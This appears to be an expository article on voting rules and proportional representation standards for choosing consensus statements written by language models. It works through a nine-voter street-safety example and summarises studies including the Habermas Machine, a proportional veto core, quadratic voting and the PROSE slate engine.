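Chooi and colleagues also object to the property itself. A generator might write 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and people might see the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method elects it, just as it would if there were only one neutral statement. Chooi and colleagues think the number of neutral statements should count as evidence that the insult is a fringe option.

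### A veto in proportion to size

To give that evidence weight, Chooi and colleagues use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The idea is that 30% of the voters should be able to block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. More exactly, a coalition T blocks statement a if there is a set of alternatives B such that everyone in T prefers everything in B to a, and

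share of alternatives in B > 1 − (share of voters in T).

The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. The smaller a coalition is, the more alternatives it needs to block a statement.

With nine voters and four drafts, seven people can block a statement if they all prefer one particular rival, five if they prefer the same two rivals, and three if they prefer all the others. In the running example:

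- Camps A and B, with seven people, block V because they prefer M.
- Camps B and C, with five people, block S because they prefer both M and V.
- Camp A blocks N by itself, because its four members prefer everything else.
- Nobody can block M, so the core contains only M.

The veto therefore rejects the platitude in this case, but it keeps the platitude in the example with three equal camps. If each proposal there is some camp's last choice, the three people in that camp can block it. No coalition is large enough to block V, because only three people prefer any given rival. V is then the only statement in the core, whether people would rate it at 5 or at 1.

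A generator can write a practically unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues replace the share of alternatives with the probability that the generator writes one of them. They also add a tolerance, ε, to the right-hand side of the inequality, which makes blocking harder. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it. Zero is the best score, and higher scores mean worse common ground. In the running example, M scores 0, V 0.03, S 0.06 and N 0.53.

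To find a good statement, the organiser collects many drafts, picks a voter at random, and asks her to strike out the draft she likes least. The organiser repeats this with newly chosen voters until one draft remains.

With few drafts, the result depends heavily on who happens to vote. If the organiser runs the procedure on the four drafts in the running example, three random strikes determine the winner. M survives about 66% of the time, V 17%, S 15% and N 1%.

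Chooi and colleagues calculate how many drafts and strikes are needed for a reliable result. An organiser needs about ln(1/0.05)/0.1, or 30, drafts to be 95% confident that at least one has a critical ε of at most 0.1. By the same formula, the 16 drafts in one run of the Habermas Machine are enough for an ε of 0.19, which is nearly one person in a group of five. All 64 drafts are enough for 0.05.

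Identifying the right draft is much harder than generating a set that contains it. For the same ε and confidence, the formula in their proof requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many strikes. These numbers don't depend on population size but grow roughly with 1/ε², and the researchers prove that no procedure can avoid this growth in the worst case.

People may find it easier to compare two drafts than to pick the worst from a long list. But with n people and m drafts, finding a statement in the core can take at least nm/2 such comparisons. For 20 people and 21 drafts, that is 210 comparisons, or an average of 10.5 per person.

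### The simulated elections

These are worst-case figures, and Chooi and colleagues got good results from much smaller samples in simulations. They gave a language model 100 invented personas at a time, based partly on US census data. For each persona the model wrote a statement and ranked all 100 statements. Each counting rule then saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and the researchers checked its winner against the full set. They repeated this 40 times on most topics. The average critical ε on the three most polarising topics was:

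| How the winner was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |

The five counting rules performed in the same order on the three less polarising topics and on data from real votes, including those in the Habermas Machine experiments. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random on all six topics.

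The Schulze method's average critical ε on abortion is 0.0108, more than ten times the veto rule's but still only about one voter in a hundred. The stronger argument for a veto concerns rare bad results. In the worst 1% of the abortion trials, the critical ε was at least 0.14 under the Schulze method and 0.33 under plurality, compared with 0.016 under the veto rule.

Chooi and colleagues also prompted every persona in the simulation to write a "bridging statement" that aimed for common ground, so blunt demands were probably scarce from the start. The researchers didn't measure vagueness.

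### Common ground or inoffensive text

The veto rule, Borda and Schulze did best in the simulation, and they are also the rules that elect V in the example with three equal camps. Instant runoff and plurality did worst, and they reject V because nobody ranks it first. A rule can come close to the core partly because it can elect a statement that is nobody's favourite. That is useful when the second choice is a real compromise, but rankings don't show whether it is a compromise or a platitude.

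Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write a statement knowing only the topic, and this generic statement was not reliably close to the core. On abortion it averaged 0.0103 (lower is closer to the core), about the same as the Schulze winner. On the other five topics it did worse than the Schulze winner, and on trust in elections it did worse than a random statement. When all the voters were conservatives, its average on abortion rose to 0.2775. A statement written to be balanced can still offend the group voting on it.

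The veto protects minorities from statements they rank near the bottom, and whether this favours vague text depends on the other drafts. Suppose the generator writes seven versions of V and one each of M, S and N for the original nine people. Camp C, which has two of the nine voters, prefers the seven platitudes and N to M. Those eight statements make up 80% of the drafts, and a camp of that size needs only a little over 78% to block M. Two people can therefore veto the 20 mph limit near schools, which the other seven prefer to V, and only the platitudes remain in the core. The Schulze method would still elect M, because independence of clones prevents a generator from defeating a specific proposal by adding more platitudes. The same property let the insult win in the example with 99 neutral statements.

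Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, repeatedly picking a voter at random and writing a statement from that person's point of view. If this produced each camp's favourite in proportion to its size, the pile would have four versions of S, three of M, two of N and none of V. Nobody could then block M or S. If someone added V, camps A and B could block it, because seven of the nine people would prefer a third of the pile to it.

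## Rating and points ballots and when they favour specific statements

In the example with three equal camps, people ranked the vague statement second whether they would have rated it 5 out of 6 or only 1. Rating ballots record that difference. If each of the nine people rates their own camp's proposal 6 and the other two 0, every proposal gets 18 points. The vague statement, "streets should be safe for everyone", then wins with 45 points if everyone rates it 5, but loses with 9 if everyone rates it 1.

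This doesn't mean that rating ballots favour specific text. The winner still depends on how the organiser combines the ratings, as the running example shows:

| Statement | Sum | Median | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V** (safe streets) | 27 | 3 | **3** |
| **M** (20 mph near schools) | **35** | **4** | 2 |
| **S** (20 mph on all residential streets) | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| **N** (more crossings) | 15 | 1 | 0 |

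M wins on the sum and on the median, which is the fifth-highest of the nine ratings. V wins when the statements are compared by their lowest rating, because camp C gives M only 2.

Each of these counts can be worked out from the approvals at different thresholds. A statement's lowest rating is the highest threshold at which everyone approves it, and its median is the highest threshold at which a majority does. The sum adds up the approvals at every threshold from 1 to 6. For M that is 9 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 3 + 0, or 35, and for V it is 9 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 0 + 0, or 27. An organiser who uses the sum doesn't have to pick a single threshold, which might favour V.

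Fish and colleagues generalise the median and the lowest rating by scoring a statement by its r-th highest rating, where r ranges from 1 to the number of people. When r equals the number of people, the best statement is what they call a "lowest common denominator", and when r is small, it may suit only a narrow coalition. With the nine people in the running example, V wins when r is 8 or 9, M when it is 5, 6 or 7, and S when it is 3 or 4. The later *Generative Social Choice* paper instead fixes a rating level and counts how many people rate a statement at or above it. This treats each rating ballot as a series of approval ballots, one for each level.

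The ambiguous statements that Dong and colleagues studied lost strong supporters without gaining many opponents. This lowers the sum of a statement's ratings but may not change its lowest rating.

### When a vague statement has the highest sum

A short calculation shows how good a vague statement has to be to win on the sum. Suppose there are k camps with m people each. Every camp rates its own statement H and the other camps' statements 0, and everyone rates the vague statement v. Each camp's statement then gets mH points and the vague one gets kmv, so the vague statement wins when

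v > H/k.

When H = 6, the threshold for a vague statement is 3 with two camps, 2 with three and 1 with six, so a vague statement needs lower ratings to win when the group is split into more camps. With three camps, it can win even if everyone rates it below the midpoint of the scale.

Fish and colleagues give a two-person example of the same effect. Each person has a specific statement that she rates 3 and the other person rates 0, and both rate a less specific statement 2. Any statement that both rate above 3/2 beats the specific ones, so the less specific statement wins by 4 points to 3. They argue that if two statements can be published, these two people are better served by their own.

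The calculation assumes that camps rate each other's proposals 0. If they rate them L instead, the bar rises to L + (H − L)/k, which is 2.67 with three camps and L = 1. If camps differ in size, the largest camp's share of the group replaces 1/k. With L = 0, a camp with 60% of the people raises the bar to 3.6, so a vague statement has little chance against a large and enthusiastic majority.

A specific compromise can make it even harder for a vague statement to win, because the vague statement then has to beat the compromise's average rating. In the running example, the compromise M averages 3.89. The vague statement V loses with a rating of 3 from everyone, but if all nine people rated it 4, it would beat M by 36 points to 35. Organisers who want a specific winner may therefore gain more from a generator that writes good compromises than from a change of ballot.

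In the example with three equal camps, a vague statement that everyone rates 1 wins whether the winner is chosen by median or by lowest rating. Six of the nine people rate each specific proposal 0, so its median and lowest rating are both 0.

A vague winner with a low average can be a reasonable result. If a rating of 2 represents a third as much benefit as a rating of 6, a statement that all three camps rate 2 does the group as much good as any one camp's proposal. But a group that needs a statement it can act on may prefer to keep drafting. Ratings make this possible because the organiser can announce beforehand that a statement needs an average of at least, say, 4 to be adopted.

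### A scale that asks for close fit

The bar applies to the rating people give the vague statement, and that rating depends on the question. If the ballot asks only whether people agree that streets should be safe for everyone, all nine may answer 6. V would then have 54 points, and no other statement could beat it.

Fish and colleagues asked people how well a statement captured their viewpoint, which is harder for a platitude to satisfy. The seven levels ran from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). Only the bottom two, "very poorly" and "poorly", are clearly unfavourable. A rating of 2 meant "moderately" and the midpoint, 3, meant "well", with "very well" and "excellently" between that and the top. The researchers made the scale lopsided so that people could distinguish a statement they generally agreed with from one that matched their views in detail. The usual symmetrical scale has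 fewer favourable levels for making that distinction.

The instructions also encouraged participants to favour specific statements by telling them that an ideal summary would capture all their thoughts and feelings, include their reasoning, and "be concrete and actionable". After each rating, participants had to explain which parts they agreed and disagreed with, and what they wanted added or made more concrete. Having to write this down would make it hard to overlook that a statement was empty.

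We don't know how much each of these features contributed, because the researchers didn't try the same statements with a plain agreement scale. The study also didn't test the scale on a real platitude. In early tests the generator had produced lines such as "Abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic", so the team built a filter for statements that expressed no opinion. None of the statements in the main study triggered it.

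Asking people how closely a statement fits their view also doesn't make a specific statement popular if few people hold that position. Before the system generated any statements, 100 participants rated five examples on this scale. Fish and colleagues matched each person with the example they rated highest, and divided anyone with a tie between the tied statements. The largest group, 32.5 people, went to a statement that abortion should be a personal decision between a woman and her doctor. The smallest, 8.3 people, went to the only example with a time limit, which would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards.

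### The ratings in the abortion study

The system produced its slate of five statements from those 100 people's answers. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the written answers and asked it for five statements in one go. A separate sample of 100 US residents then rated all ten statements.

The average of all these ratings was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". To judge each slate as a whole, Fish and colleagues matched every person with one of its statements. They assigned 20 people to each statement and chose the matching with the highest average rating.

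| | Generated slate | Baseline slate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who chose "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People who chose "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who chose less than "well" | 1 | 3 |

So 84 of the 100 people put their matched statement at one of the top two levels. But much of the gap between the averages of 2.74 and 5.31 comes from the matching. The lower average includes the ratings that opponents of abortion gave to statements in favour of it, and the reverse. The 20 people matched with the statement that abortion should be illegal in most cases were very critical of the three that supported broad legal access. Excluding each person's two matched ratings, one from each slate, the remaining eight averaged about 2.1.

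Taking each person's highest rating raises the average even if the ratings are random. If people rated five statements at random, with all seven levels equally likely, their highest ratings would average 5.27, almost the same as the figure for the generated slate. Chance has less effect on the real ratings, because the three statements for broad legal access are nearly identical and people rated them alike. Most participants therefore had about three distinct options, and the highest of three random ratings averages 4.71.

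The researchers matched the baseline the same way, so 5.31 and 5.15 can be compared fairly, and the difference is small. The high averages show that nearly everyone could find a statement close to their own view on either slate, but not how well any one statement would do if the whole group had to adopt it.

Statements could also get high ratings for fit without much detail. The three statements for legal access clearly take a side, but none mentions how late in a pregnancy abortion should be available. A legislator would have to settle that question, and people who disagreed about it could all have given these statements a rating of "exceptionally".

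### The numbers behind the words

An organiser has to give each level a number to add up ratings, and the choice of numbers can change the winner. If the top level in the running example were worth 8 instead of 6, S would have 38 points and beat M, which nobody rates at the top. If every level from 3 upwards were worth 3, V would keep its 27 points and M would fall to 25. Widening the gaps between the top levels helps statements with enthusiastic supporters, and narrowing them helps statements that everyone finds tolerable. Fish and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels, so any numbers that rise from one level to the next give the same slate.

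Evidence from voting advice websites suggests that the numbers assigned to each answer can greatly affect the result. These sites ask people whether they agree with a series of policy statements, then recommend the candidates whose answers are closest. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) studied a Danish site with 29 questions. They had no access to users' answers, so they simulated 10,000 voters by taking real candidates' answers and altering some of them. The site treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from neutral to "agree". Making the first step twice as long as the second changed the best-matching candidates for 37.7% of the simulated voters.

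A short step between "agree" and "strongly agree" favoured candidates with strong positions, the opposite of its effect in the sums above. This is because the site measures the distance between a voter's answers and a candidate's, so a shorter step reduces the penalty for a candidate who is more extreme than the voter. The study shows that organisers should check whether the same statement wins under other reasonable point values, but it can't be used to predict which statements would gain in a vote on drafts.

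A related problem is that predicted ratings can hide how strongly someone might dislike a draft. When Fish and colleagues had a model predict a rating, they averaged the possible levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This produces few ties. But if the model assigns equal probability to a person rating a draft 0 or 6, her predicted rating is 3, the same as if she were certain to rate it 3. The average is suitable for adding up ratings, but it could mislead when drafts are compared by their lowest rating, because a divisive draft would seem to have no strong opponents.

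### People who use the scale differently

Two people with the same opinion may give different ratings. Knudsen and colleagues cite research which found that individuals and groups differ systematically in how readily they choose the extreme options. A specific statement often depends on high ratings from its own camp, so a reluctance to give them can lower its total more than a vague statement's. Suppose camp A never rates anything above 4 and so gives S 4, M 3, V 2 and N 0. S drops from 30 points to 22, while V, the vague statement, drops only from 27 to 23 and moves ahead of S.

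The usual remedy is to normalise the ratings, for example by stretching each person's ballot so that her lowest rating becomes 0 and her highest 6. Camp A's ratings then become 6, 4.5, 3 and 0. Once the other camps' ballots are stretched the same way, M has 40 points, S 28.5, V 27 and N 12, and S is ahead of V again.

However, normalisation treats cautious and indifferent people the same way. If camp A chose low ratings because it didn't care much about street safety, stretching them would give it more influence than its opinions justify. Normalisation also removes information about how good people think the drafts are. Someone who rates the best draft 1 and the rest 0 ends up with the same ballot as someone who rates the best draft 6 and the rest 0, so a rule that requires a minimum average has to use the original ratings.

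### People who exaggerate

Rating ballots also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose camp A's favourite statement is S, and it would honestly rate the compromise M 4. If it instead rates S 6 and everything else 0, while the other camps vote honestly, the exaggeration makes S win with 30 points to M's 19.

Exaggeration doesn't always help specific statements. If everyone in all three camps exaggerates, giving 6 to the statements they like better than their own average and 0 to the rest, the result is the same as in the approval vote with that threshold, which M won. V moves from third place on the sum to second, because camps B and C raise their middling rating of it to the maximum.

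Using the median rating instead of the sum gives people less reason to exaggerate. Camp B already rates M above M's median of 4, so raising its rating from 5 to 6 doesn't change the median. But people can still lower a median by moving their ratings from one side of it to the other. If camp A alone exaggerates as before, M's median falls from 4 to 2 while V's stays at 3, so V wins even though camp A honestly prefers M.

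The median doesn't depend on how far above or below it the other ratings are, so it also loses much of the intensity that the ballot recorded. For example, S has a median of 2 whether camp A rates it 6 or 3. Ties are also common, because a seven-level scale allows only seven possible medians when the number of voters is odd.

Ratings can cluster at the top of a scale even when nobody is voting strategically. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) describes how Americans may say they strongly support a policy because their party does, which gives them the same answer as people who care deeply about it. The paper attributes this problem to the fact that a strong answer requires no trade-off, so a person can strongly support every policy on the list.

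### Points that people have to divide

A points ballot gives each person a fixed number of points, so giving more to one statement leaves fewer for the others. Suppose everyone in the running example has 100 points and divides them in proportion to their ratings. M then gets 296 points, S 239, V 229 and N 136, which is the same order as with the sum of ratings.

People have a reason not to divide their points like that. Each extra point for a draft uses up just one of a person's points, however many she has already given it, so she does best by giving them all to the draft where a point helps her most. If she doesn't know which drafts are leading, that is her favourite. When everyone reasons this way, S gets 400 points, M 300, N 200 and V none. The points ballot has then become plurality voting, which rejects both the platitude and the compromise.

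Quadratic voting gives people a reason to spread their support, because each further vote for the same statement takes more credits than the last. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and v votes take v². *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) places the method between approval voting and cumulative voting, which is another name for dividing a budget of points.

Let gⱼ be what a person expects to gain from one more vote for statement j, and let vⱼ be the number of votes she gives it. She wants the largest total of gⱼvⱼ that her budget allows, and the budget limits the total of vⱼ². At the best allocation, the last bit of budget adds the same gain for every statement, so gⱼ/(2vⱼ) is the same for all of them and her votes are proportional to her gains. If she cares three times as much about one statement as about another, she gives it three times as many votes.

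*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports a result by Lalley and Weyl that supports the quadratic price. They showed that it is the only price of its kind under which vote totals match what the whole group prefers, provided voters agree on how likely one more vote is to change the outcome.

Some versions also let people buy votes against a statement. In the running example, suppose a person's gain from a vote is her rating of the statement minus her average rating of all four, which again assumes that she doesn't know which statement is leading. With 100 credits each, the nine people give M a net 26 votes, S 5, V 1 and N −33. V gets almost no net votes because all three camps rate it close to their own average and spend their credits on the other statements.

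However, quadratic voting doesn't remove a vague statement's advantage in a divided group. When the camps are equal in size and their ratings follow the same pattern, they all spend their credits in the same way, so the statements rank in the same order as they do by sum of ratings. A vague statement rated above H/k would still win.

A fixed budget also acts as a kind of normalisation. Camp B rates M 2.25 points above its average rating and gives it 7.6 votes per person. Camp A rates S 2.75 points above its average but gives it only 6.4, because it also uses part of its budget to vote against N, which it strongly dislikes. Votes are therefore better at showing what each person cares about most than at showing who cares more.

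### How well these ballots record intensity

Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether quadratic voting measures intensity better than ordinary survey questions do. They asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policy issues and assigned each person at random to one of three methods:

- Some people said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
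- Others answered the same questions and also said how important each issue was to them personally, on a five-point scale.
- The rest had 100 credits with which to buy votes for or against the ten policies at the quadratic price.

Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. A good measure of intensity should distinguish people who acted from those who only said they agreed.

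The plain questions did reasonably well. Adding the question about importance improved on them somewhat, and quadratic voting improved on them most consistently. It was particularly useful among people who would have chosen the same answer on an ordinary scale, because the number of votes they bought revealed meaningful differences between them. Votes also distinguished people who would benefit from a policy from those it wouldn't affect, two groups that the plain questions did little to distinguish.

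This is good evidence because it compares answers with behaviour. Its main limitation here is that participants divided their credits among ten separate issues, and someone may care about guns but hardly at all about the minimum wage. Four drafts on street safety give people less to trade off, and the differences may be too fine to express in credits. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that some people may find the method too demanding and take shortcuts. If the budget is too tight, people may cut votes at random to free up credits.

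The follow-up question about importance could be a simpler option for a vote on drafts. An organiser could ask how much each person agrees with a draft, then how much it matters to them that the group adopts it. Cavaillé and colleagues multiplied the two answers, which expanded a seven-level scale to one from −15 to +15. A platitude might get full agreement but a low score for importance. People could still exaggerate without penalty, and nobody seems to have tried this method on statements written by a language model.

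Other studies have asked voters what they think of the formats. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 city projects with six ballots. The students said ranking five projects and distributing ten points captured their preferences best, and they most often recommended the ranking to cities. In a survey for *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 75% of respondents preferred cumulative voting to ranking and 19% preferred ranking. But when asked to choose between accuracy and simplicity in general, the same people leaned towards a simple, less accurate method. These answers show which ballots people find expressive, but not whether the points reflect how strongly they feel.

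Both kinds of budget also make near-duplicates compete for the same credits, which is a drawback when a language model writes the drafts. A person who likes four versions of one proposal equally can give each of them the top score on a rating ballot. With 100 points to divide, she can give each version only 25. With quadratic voting she can give each version five votes, half of the ten she could give a single version. If the generator writes four versions of S and one of V, this splitting penalises only the specific proposal, so the organiser should merge near-duplicates before handing out any points.

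## Choosing one statement or a set of statements from the ballots

A single winning statement has to represent the whole group, including members who want opposite things. The drafter can look for a compromise, like M in the running example, or leave out whatever people disagree about. A slate gives the drafter much less reason to leave things out, because its statements may contradict each other. For example, a council can publish both "20 mph on all residential streets" and "no new limits" as views residents hold, even though it can't adopt both.

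*Habermolt* compares ten ways of producing a single statement. In some, a language model reads every opinion and writes the statement in one call. In others, agents rank 15 deliberately different drafts, or both write and rank the drafts. The paper reports a trade-off between how representative a statement is and how easily someone could act on it. Beyond some point, a method can improve one only by worsening the other.

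A slate can also protect a minority by giving it a share of the slate in proportion to its size. The veto rule that Chooi and colleagues propose for a single winner instead lets a minority block statements in proportion to its size. In the example with three equal camps, the vague statement won under the Schulze method because everyone ranked it second. A slate of three can list each camp's own proposal and leave out the vague statement, even if everyone rates it 5 out of 6.

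### Adding up ratings across the slate

Slates can still fill up with vague statements if the organiser scores them the wrong way. The two-person example from Fish and colleagues shows how, once it includes a second version of the less specific statement and two of the four can be published:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's own | 3 | 0 |
| Person 2's own | 0 | 3 |
| Less specific, first version | 2 | 2 |
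| Less specific, second version | 2 | 2 |

One way to score a slate is to add up each person's ratings of every statement on it. The two specific statements then give each person 3 + 0 = 3 points and the two less specific ones give 2 + 2 = 4, so the less specific pair wins. The alternative is to match each person with one statement that represents her and count only her rating of that statement. The specific pair then wins, because it gives each person 3 points and the other pair gives 2.

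Fish and colleagues choose the matching approach and treat each statement as a complete viewpoint. They warn that spreading a person's claim to representation over several statements would lead to slates of "vague, inoffensive statements" that show little about how opinions are distributed. Two established standards of proportionality, extended justified representation and full justified representation, add up a person's ratings across statements and rule out the specific pair.

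The problem gets worse as slates get longer. Suppose k people each rate their own statement H and everyone else's 0, and the slate has k places. A slate of their own statements gives each person H points, while a slate of k platitudes that everyone rates v gives each person kv. The platitudes win when v > H/k, which is also the threshold for a single vague statement to win on the sum of ratings. For example, if three equal camps each rate their own proposal 6, a slate of those proposals gives everyone 6 points, while three versions of "streets should be safe for everyone", each rated 3, give everyone 9.

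Adding up makes more sense when the statements are separate measures a council could carry out together, since a resident may well want both a crossing and a speed camera. It works badly when the statements are rival summaries of what people think.

### Balanced justified representation

Matching everyone with her favourite statement isn't enough to make a slate proportional. Suppose six of nine people want speed limits and three want crossings. A slate with one statement on limits and two on crossings offers everyone a statement she likes, but the people who want limits get only a third of the slate even though they are two thirds of the group.

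Fish and colleagues therefore require each statement to represent an equal share of the group. Their standard, balanced justified representation, also says that no group large enough to deserve a statement may be ignored if its members agree on one. To write this in symbols, let n be the number of people, k the number of places, uᵢ(a) person i's rating of statement a, and ω(i) the statement that represents her. A slate meets the standard if there is some way to match people with statements such that each statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down, and there is no group T, statement a and rating level θ for which

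- |T| ≥ n/k,
- uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for everyone in T, and
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in T.

The statement a can be any possible text, including one that nobody has written yet.

Because the level θ is common to the whole group, this rule is weaker than one that excludes every large enough group whose members would all prefer another statement. Fish and colleagues show that the stronger rule can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose three people rank three statements X > Z > Y, Y > X > Z and Z > Y > X, and three more people have the same pattern of preferences over three other statements. If only three statements can be chosen, one of the trios gets at most one. If that one is X, the second and third people would both prefer Y, and two people out of six are enough to claim one of the three places.

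### Filling the places one at a time

The selection process has four steps:

1. Divide the number of people by the number of places. With nine people and three places, each statement will represent three people.
2. Find the statement whose third-highest rating, among the people not yet matched, is as high as possible.
3. Add it to the slate, match it with the three people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
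4. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate is full.

This process always meets the standard if the ratings are right and the generator finds the best statement. Suppose three or more people would all rate some statement at θ or above. Until the process matches one of them to a statement, the whole group is still waiting, so that statement is available with at least three ratings of θ or more. The statement the process picks when it first matches one of them must do at least as well, so that person rates it θ or higher, and the group can't say that all of its members were ignored.

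In the running example, the process compares these third-highest ratings:

| Place | People still unmatched | V | M | S | N | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 from A, 3 from B, 2 from C | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | S |
| 2 | 1 from A, 3 from B, 2 from C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | M |
| 3 | 1 from A, 2 from C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | V |

S represents three members of camp A, and M represents camp B. That leaves one person who wants 20 mph everywhere and two who want no new limits. The vague statement, V, gets the last place in the set because it is the only one all three can tolerate.

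A slate of S, M and N would also meet the standard. Camp C's two members would then get N, which they rate 6. Only the leftover member of camp A would have a complaint, and one person is too few to claim a place. The average rating of people's matched statements would rise from 4.67 to 5. An organiser who prefers specific text could pick the slate with the highest average among those that meet the standard, but here that would match one person with a statement she rates 0.

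The choice also depends on how many places the slate has. If it has one, the process compares the lowest of each statement's nine ratings and picks V. A slate with nine places has room for everyone's favourite and leaves out V, but it doesn't summarise anything.

### The last place in the abortion study

Something similar happened in the abortion study, where the first four statements took clear sides. The fifth would allow abortion when the mother's life is in danger, and in cases of rape or incest "within an early timeframe", and it called for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. It was much more specific than V, but it took no position on whether abortion should be legal in other circumstances, which was the main question the other four answered.

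With five places on the slate, a group needed 20 people to claim one. Only about eight people favoured a first-trimester limit, and no statement on the slate mentioned such a limit. The baseline slate included a statement allowing abortion up to "the first or second trimester" and another that would ban it in all cases. A proportional slate can leave out specific positions because few people hold them, while giving three of its five places to nearly identical statements for a large majority.

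The researchers checked how close each slate came to breaking the standard by looking for groups that would have had a complaint if they had been bigger. They used ratings from the second sample of 100 people and drew each slate's rival statements from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the generated slate and nine for the baseline, both well short of 20. However, the test covers only ten of all the possible statements to which the standard applies.

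When Fish and colleagues asked a language model for the statement with the best r-th highest rating, the text hardly changed with r. So they had to find groups of like-minded people by other means and ask the model only to write a statement for each group. Besides groups of 20, they tried groups of five and ten, expecting closer agreement and more specific text from the smaller groups. But the vaguest statement on the final slate came from a group of ten.

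For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group that the slate didn't represent.

### PROSE and the price of a word

A fixed number of places causes some of these difficulties. In *Generative Social Choice* (2025), the successor to that study, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia replace the fixed number with a limit on the slate's total word count. Their system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), takes any text people have written as input and uses GPT-4o to write statements and predict ratings.

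PROSE requires more supporters for longer statements. With n people and a budget of B words, a statement of c words needs at least cn/B supporters, rounded up. For example, if 80 people share a budget of 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a 20-word statement needs at least ten supporters.

PROSE starts at the highest level of support, a predicted score of 5.5 out of 6. It requests statements of up to 80 words, then shorter and shorter ones, and counts how many people would support each at that level. When a statement has as many supporters as its length requires, PROSE adds it and sets aside that number of people. It moves down to a score of 5, and later to 4.5 and below, only when no statement of any length has enough support.

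If every statement counts equally toward the limit and there are three places, this method picks the same slate as before in the running example. S has enough support at level 6, M at 5 and V at 3. A word budget changes the result. All four statements are six words long, so if the nine people share 27 words equally, each has three, and any statement needs only two supporters. At level 6, camp A has enough words for S and a second version of it, and camp C has enough for N. At level 5, two people from camp B use their words on M. V is never chosen because only one person has words left, and her three are too few.

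Smaller camps can therefore get their own specific statements if they keep them short. But the example also ends with a near-duplicate and one person who has room for only a slogan, and both happened in the real slates. One slate on birth control ended with "Disappointing", and one on an obesity drug ended with "Disappointed hope". PROSE drops its usual minimum length at the lowest level of support so that everyone gets something.

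Boehmer and colleagues explain how the near-duplicates arise. A long statement may narrowly miss the support it needs at a high level. A shorter statement then gets enough support, including from a few people who also support the long one, and PROSE sets them aside. When the level drops, the long statement has too few supporters without those people.

### Scoring generic text

GPT-4o tended to give short, generic statements high predicted ratings. PROSE corrects for this by having it score agreement and specificity separately, each from 1 to 6, and combining them:

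score = agreement − w × (6 − specificity)/5

The organiser sets the weight w. Boehmer and colleagues used 1, which is a mild penalty for vagueness. A platitude that a person fully agrees with, but that has the lowest specificity, scores 6 − 1 = 5. A fully detailed statement that matches about three quarters of what she thinks has an agreement score of 4 and loses nothing for specificity. The platitude would still gain her support first. With w = 3, the platitude would score 3 and the detailed statement would gain her support first.

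Specificity here is the number of details from the person's own text that appear in the statement. If a resident writes only that cars go too fast, PROSE has no basis for choosing "20 mph" over "slower traffic".

Errors in the predictions also weaken the guarantee. If every predicted rating is within β points of the truth and the generator is otherwise perfect, the guarantee only rules out ignoring a large enough group by a margin of more than 2β. With β = 1, PROSE could give camp B the vague statement, which the camp rates 3, even though the camp rates M 5. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other method with access to the same kind of predictions can guarantee a smaller margin.

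They also prove that their length-based standard implies extended justified representation, which the specific pair failed in the two-person example, provided that people rate two joined statements at the sum of their separate ratings. Under that assumption, both people would rate the two less specific statements 4 when joined, and prefer the joined text to their own statements. The assumption seems doubtful for platitudes, since saying twice that streets should be safe doesn't capture anyone's view twice as well.

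### How PROSE compared with simpler methods

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets. Three contained 80 online drug reviews each. Two of these were about a birth control pill, one with review scores spread evenly and one with only extreme and middling scores, and the third was about an obesity drug. The fourth dataset contained the comments of 41 participants in the Bowling Green Polis conversation. The slates had a budget of 160 words for the review datasets and 164 for Bowling Green.

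There were four baselines:

- "Fixed number" was a version of PROSE that chose five statements of any length.
- "Clustering" sorted people into groups by the similarity of their texts, and gave each group a statement with its share of the words.
- "One prompt" gave GPT-4o everyone's text and asked for a proportional slate.
- "Topic only" made the same request without showing the model any of the texts.

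The table gives people's average rating of their matched statement, on a scale from 1 to 6. The percentages are the share of 100 test statements that revealed a group the slate had ignored, so lower is better.

| Method | Birth control, even | Birth control, uneven | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Fixed number | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
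| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

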